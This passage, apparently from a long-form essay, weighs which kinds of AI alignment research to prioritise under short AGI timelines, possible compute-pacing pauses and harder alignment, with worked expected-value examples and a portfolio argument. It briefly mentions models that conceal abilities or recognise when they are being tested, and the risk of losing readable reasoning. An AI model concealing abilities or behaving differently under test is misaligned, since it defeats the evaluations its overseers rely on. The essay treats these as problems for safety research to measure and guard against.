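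Somebody also has to get the AIs to do the research. Jurkovic replied to Nesov that a company's AI workforce is unlikely to pursue a direction that the company's leaders don't respect, so researchers with long-term agendas should work on their credibility. John Wentworth thought company leaders would matter much less, because no company stays far ahead for long, and as long as one of them sells access to a leading model, outsiders can use it for their own agendas. Lucas Teixeira answered that once AI automates research, companies will keep most of their computing power for themselves. Thane Ruthenis added that they may stop selling models that are too useful for cyberattacks, and that if progress accelerates, a 90-day lag could be as large as the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

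Anthropic's employees use models that outsiders do not have, but outsiders can still do a lot with the models available to them. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) reports that a researcher at Resolution, the organisation where Geoffrey Irving works, had AI agents translate a major theorem about the geometry of equations into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and produced about 600,000 lines. Resolution has already used the result to extend a theory of how neural networks learn.

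That is roughly the handover Nesov describes, with one large difference. The agents followed a 112-page plan that kept close to the existing literature, so people already knew what to prove and that it was true. In agent foundations, much of the difficulty is working out what to prove.

The handover works only if people can check what the AIs do, so one commenter concluded that researchers should first develop ways to check it and find out whether the handover can succeed at all. A theorist can therefore preserve more of an unfinished project's value by leaving a precise problem with a test for a correct solution, which is much easier to hand over than five half-written papers. Jurkovic suggested delaying the parts that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering much easier, though he conceded that working software can help persuade a company to take an agenda seriously.

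### Comparing kinds of research

Shorter timelines leave less time for every kind of work, so the table shows which kinds become more or less attractive relative to the others.

| Kind of work | If AGI comes sooner | If a pause is likelier | If alignment is harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving present training methods | Gains | Depends on what the pause restricts | Loses |
| Interpretability | Present tools gain, long-term aims lose | Long-term aims gain | Gains |
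| Evaluations and outside assessments | Gains | Gains, and may make the pause possible | Gains as a source of warnings |
| Automating alignment research | Gains | Gains if researchers can still use the best models | Gains only if people can check the results |
| Agent foundations and other theory | Loses, though less if AIs can continue it | Gains most from a long pause | Gains, unless it needs too many decades |
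| Training new researchers | Long courses lose, short ones may gain | Gains | Gains |

### Improving present training methods

This work produces useful results quickly, so it remains valuable when timelines are short. But Chen and colleagues' agents can already do much of it cheaply, so a person who adds another method contributes less than they would have a year ago. They can contribute more by finding failures that nobody has measured and building the benchmarks that agents need.

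If alignment is very hard, improvements to today's models may not carry over to AI that is more capable than its overseers. The example therefore gives A a score of zero, which is probably too low because a better-behaved model is also a safer research assistant.

A pause could help or obstruct this work, depending on the rules. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies move computing power from capabilities research to customers and safety. In their example, a company cuts the share of its computing power spent on capabilities research from 64% to 19% and raises the share for other research, including safety, from 4% to 11%. Other research then has almost three times as much computing power, as well as more time.

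Someone would have to decide which research counts as safety. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather restrict some harmless work than let capabilities research through. They exempt narrow safety work, but say that dropping the exemption would make the rule easier to apply. Training methods are hard to classify because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. The rule would barely affect theory, since it can ignore work that uses little computing power.

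Companies can also protect a safety advantage they already have. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in words people can read, and developers could lose this by training models to reason in a more efficient form. Jurkovic wants people inside the companies to argue for keeping the reasoning readable. Keeping it readable takes little research and helps immediately, so it is worth doing on any timeline.

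### Interpretability

A researcher who expects TED-AI in 2027 should put most of their effort into interpretability tools that auditors can use now, such as ways to measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The longer project of judging a model's honesty from its internals suits researchers who expect more time.

A long project is much less risky if it produces useful results along the way. If Project B produced tools that kept half its value when TED-AI arrived early, then without pacing it would beat Project A whenever *d* was above 0.14. An interpretability team can aim for such results by choosing problems whose partial solutions are useful in an audit, though it may then neglect a deeper question that yields nothing useful until the end.

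Interpretability is more valuable if alignment is technically harder, because a model's behaviour is then a worse guide to whether it is aligned. A pause would also help interpretability research by giving researchers longer to study each model before another replaced it, though it might keep them from studying the stronger models where the worst failures may appear.

### Evaluations, outside assessments and tools for a pause

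Most alignment research tries to make AI safer to build. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) lists two other things safe development depends on: knowing how risky the next step is, and being able to hold back when it is too risky. Evaluations and outside assessments help with both, and they are central to Jurkovic's advice for people who think AGI may be a year away.

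Outsiders with technical skills would make the measurements that a pause needs, such as how companies divide their computing power, and would work inside the companies to gather evidence of risk, such as abilities that models conceal. He asks company employees to give these outsiders the access and staff time they need. He also wants some people to work on alignment and control in case no pause comes, especially for the first AIs that do research on their own. He thinks their work includes getting companies to give up more for safety, such as computing power.

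The advice follows from his timeline, and someone who expects ten years could reasonably leave much of the measurement work to others.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains why computing power matters so much for a pause. Lifland wants companies to report how much computing power they use for AI research, for safety research and for customers, and auditors to check the reports. Almost any rule needs these audited reports, even one that only delays the internal use of new models, because a company could otherwise break it on computers that nobody is watching.

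Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company divides its computing power, how much of its research AI does, and how well people oversee its agents. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations monitor these figures. But it dropped METR's planned check of how it splits computing power between capabilities and safety, so outsiders still largely have to trust the company on the measurement most needed for a pause.

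The example with two projects shows why this work can be worth more than it appears to be. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period of very fast progress driven by AI research on AI, by a year. If every arrival date for TED-AI moved back by a year, Project A would almost certainly be ready in time and B's chance would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. With *d* at 40%:

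A: from 0.6 to 1.2  
B: from 0.44 to 1.1  
gain from the two projects together: 0.60 + 0.66 = 1.26 points

In a field with five projects of each kind, the gain would be 6.3 points. Measurement work that made the cap 10 percentage points more likely would then be worth 0.63 points, slightly more than doing Project A. Few projects could change the chance of a law passing by that much. But the figure leaves out the delay's benefits for safety other than research, such as giving governments time to prepare.

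Some people in the industry want these tools. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

Some of that effort could take years. Toby Ord told the interviewer Rob Wiblin about an arms agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union had to prove that they were destroying bombers. They sawed the planes in half and left the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord thinks people find solutions like this only after long thought, and that many of those who call an AI agreement impossible to verify have spent less than a day on the problem. Research on verification between rival countries is therefore slow and should start early, unlike research on auditing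 a single American company.

All this work protects people only if someone acts on it. Parts of METR's assessment of Anthropic were redacted, so an evaluation team should settle what it may publish before it starts. A method for auditing computing power will probably stay useful for longer than a test of one model, which makes it the safer choice for someone unsure about timelines.

### Automating alignment research

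If AI can do alignment research, every other kind of alignment project takes less time. Automating the research is therefore one of the few ways a hard alignment problem might be solved in time if AGI arrives soon.

In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) describes a possible plan for alignment if the race continues. If the companies most serious about alignment are six months ahead of the rest, they would stop just short of superintelligence and spend those six months on alignment research, using the most capable AI they have. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but has trouble thinking of a better one for a world without a global pause.

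The companies would need good alignment teams, problems ready to hand over and ways to tell correct work from convincing mistakes, and six months is very little time to develop these from nothing. People can prepare all of them now, and the work is useful even if the companies get only two months. Ways to check the work deserve most of the attention, because producing more answers could make things worse if people can't judge them.

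A well-designed slowdown would help alignment researchers by letting them use the best models first. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill introduced in California on 8 December that would cap the largest developers' computing power for frontier research from April 2027. It would also make them wait before using a new model to automate that research, though they could use the model for safety and security during the wait. The bill has not become law, and a company would have an incentive to describe as much of its work as possible as safety. A pause that cut off access to the best models altogether would remove alignment researchers' head start.

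### Agent foundations and other theory

Theory loses the most value when timelines shorten, and Nesov's argument offsets only part of the loss. How much it offsets depends on how theorists use their time. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that AI can now produce a decent mathematical result within an hour with little or no human help. They expect people to contribute mainly through judgement and understanding. For alignment theorists, that means spending less time on proofs and more on definitions, such as what it would mean for a system to stay correctable as it learns.

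Greater difficulty has the opposite effect. It makes the theory more valuable, because the theory may never be necessary if moderate methods are enough but could be the only thing that works if they aren't. B's 4 points in the example reflect this. The value falls again when the problem is so hard that solving it would take longer than any plausible pause.

A delay of a few months barely helps a ten-year programme. Theory gains from the possibility of a long pause. Alexander calls this Plan A, a global halt that lasts for decades if possible and gives time for alignment research or for raising human intelligence. Theorists relying on such a pause should also want people to work on verification, because a pause of decades would need it.

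### Training new researchers

Training usually takes years to pay off, so it looks like an obvious loser on short timelines. A rough calculation is kinder to it. Suppose a researcher gives up three months of work in 2027 to train a student, who then works from the start of 2028 and produces half as much as the researcher. Using the no-pacing chances from the example, TED-AI is still absent for about 35% of 2028 on average. Suppose also that if it hasn't arrived by the end of that year, it takes another five years on average:

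during 2028: 0.35 × 1 year × 0.5 ≈ 0.18 years of work  
after 2028: 0.2 × 5 years × 0.5 = 0.5 years of work  
total: about 0.68 years, for 0.25 years given up

Most of the return on the training comes from the one-in-five chance that TED-AI takes much longer, which someone who plans only for the median date would ignore. The training would still be a poor use of time if a month of work in 2027 did about three times as much good as a later month, which is possible if leverage is higher on early dates. Allowing for pacing raises the return considerably because it doubles the part that comes after 2028.

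Short timelines also change which training is worthwhile. In his comment on Nesov's post, Jurkovic expected a period in which AI agents carry out research well but manage it badly, and companies want human experts to supervise large numbers of them. A short course that teaches an experienced scientist to supervise such agents could be useful within that period, whereas a new PhD student might not finish in time. He warned that companies are less likely to hire people without recognised credentials or good relations with the company.

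AI also makes it harder to train researchers. Ord points out that a researcher who hands a four-hour task to an AI doesn't gain the understanding that comes from doing it. Etingof and Gerovitch recommend that departments rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring when they hire and teach, because a list of papers is now weaker evidence of what a person understands. Alignment programmes have the same problem, and it matters more for them if their graduates will have to check AI's work. The skills this requires are more valuable if alignment is harder, because more of the field's work would then depend on judgement.

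### The case for a mixed portfolio

Ord, whose median date for transformative AI is 2038, accepts that work for short timelines has special advantages, but he rejects blanket advice to work only on projects that pay off within a year or two. He wants people to specialise in different horizons. Mowshowitz, who takes superintelligence in 2027 much more seriously, reaches a compatible view. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it would fail on a longer timeline and has no fallback. A field with projects on different horizons can meet both conditions, though a single project rarely can.

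Uncertainty alone does not justify a mix. If A is worth 0.6 points and B 0.44, and every extra researcher adds the same amount to either, then everyone should work on A. A mix is better because of diminishing returns. If the benefit of each kind of work grows with the logarithm of the number of people doing it, the best division of the field is in proportion to the two values. With *d* at 40%:

without pacing: 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.44) ≈ 58% on A  
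allowing for pacing: 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.88) = 45% on A

Allowing for pacing reverses the decision for one researcher choosing alone, but moves only 13% of the people when the choice is made for the whole field. If everyone read the same forecast and switched together, the field would do worse than if nobody had switched, because no one would be left working on A.

What one person should do therefore depends on what others are doing. If 80% of the field already worked on A, another researcher would add almost three times as much by joining B, even without pacing:

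one more on A: 0.6 ÷ 80 = 0.0075  
one more on B: 0.44 ÷ 20 = 0.022

People disagree about which work the field neglects. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a participant called Tsvi argues that people trying to reduce existential risk put too much into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. Jurkovic thinks most non-technical people in AI safety are pursuing plans that won't pay off within 6 to 12 months. Both could be right if most of the effort goes into plans that pay off in one to ten years. Neither counts plans by how long they take to pay off, though a funder with access to many grant applications could probably do so fairly easily.

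The same reasoning applies to the split between aligning AI and slowing it down. Alexander thinks people should work as hard as they can for a global pause, which he sees as the best chance of survival, but stay able to do well in a race as a backup. He worries that some now reject the backup, for example by urging employees who care about alignment to leave AI companies. Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated the split in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* and ended up much closer together. This suggests that the disagreement is easier to reduce than the one about how likely AI is to destroy humanity, which weeks of debate hardly reduced.

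Personal fit can outweigh a large difference in value between projects. With *d* at 20% and no pacing, A is worth 2.5 times as much as B, so a theorist who would be three times as productive on B as on A should stay on B. A productivity gap that large is quite possible when the deadline is close, because someone who needs six months to learn a new field loses half the time before A's deadline at the end of 2027.

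Switching projects also has the drawback that forecasts change. Jurkovic's *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* first assumed a median of 2027 for AGI. In February 2026 he moved it to the end of 2029 because his forecasts for 2025 had been too bullish. By November his median for superintelligence, a more demanding milestone, was early 2028. A researcher who changed projects after each of these revisions would have spent much of the year getting started on new projects.

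That is a reason for most of the adjustment to come from people who can change direction easily, such as students choosing a first topic, researchers between projects and funders with uncommitted money. Everyone else should still look at the forecasts. Ord warns against using broad uncertainty to justify picking the most convenient timeline, and researchers can use "the field needs a mix" in a similar way to justify carrying on as before. A researcher who makes that argument should be able to say which AGI arrival dates their project would be useful for, and roughly how many others are already working on it.
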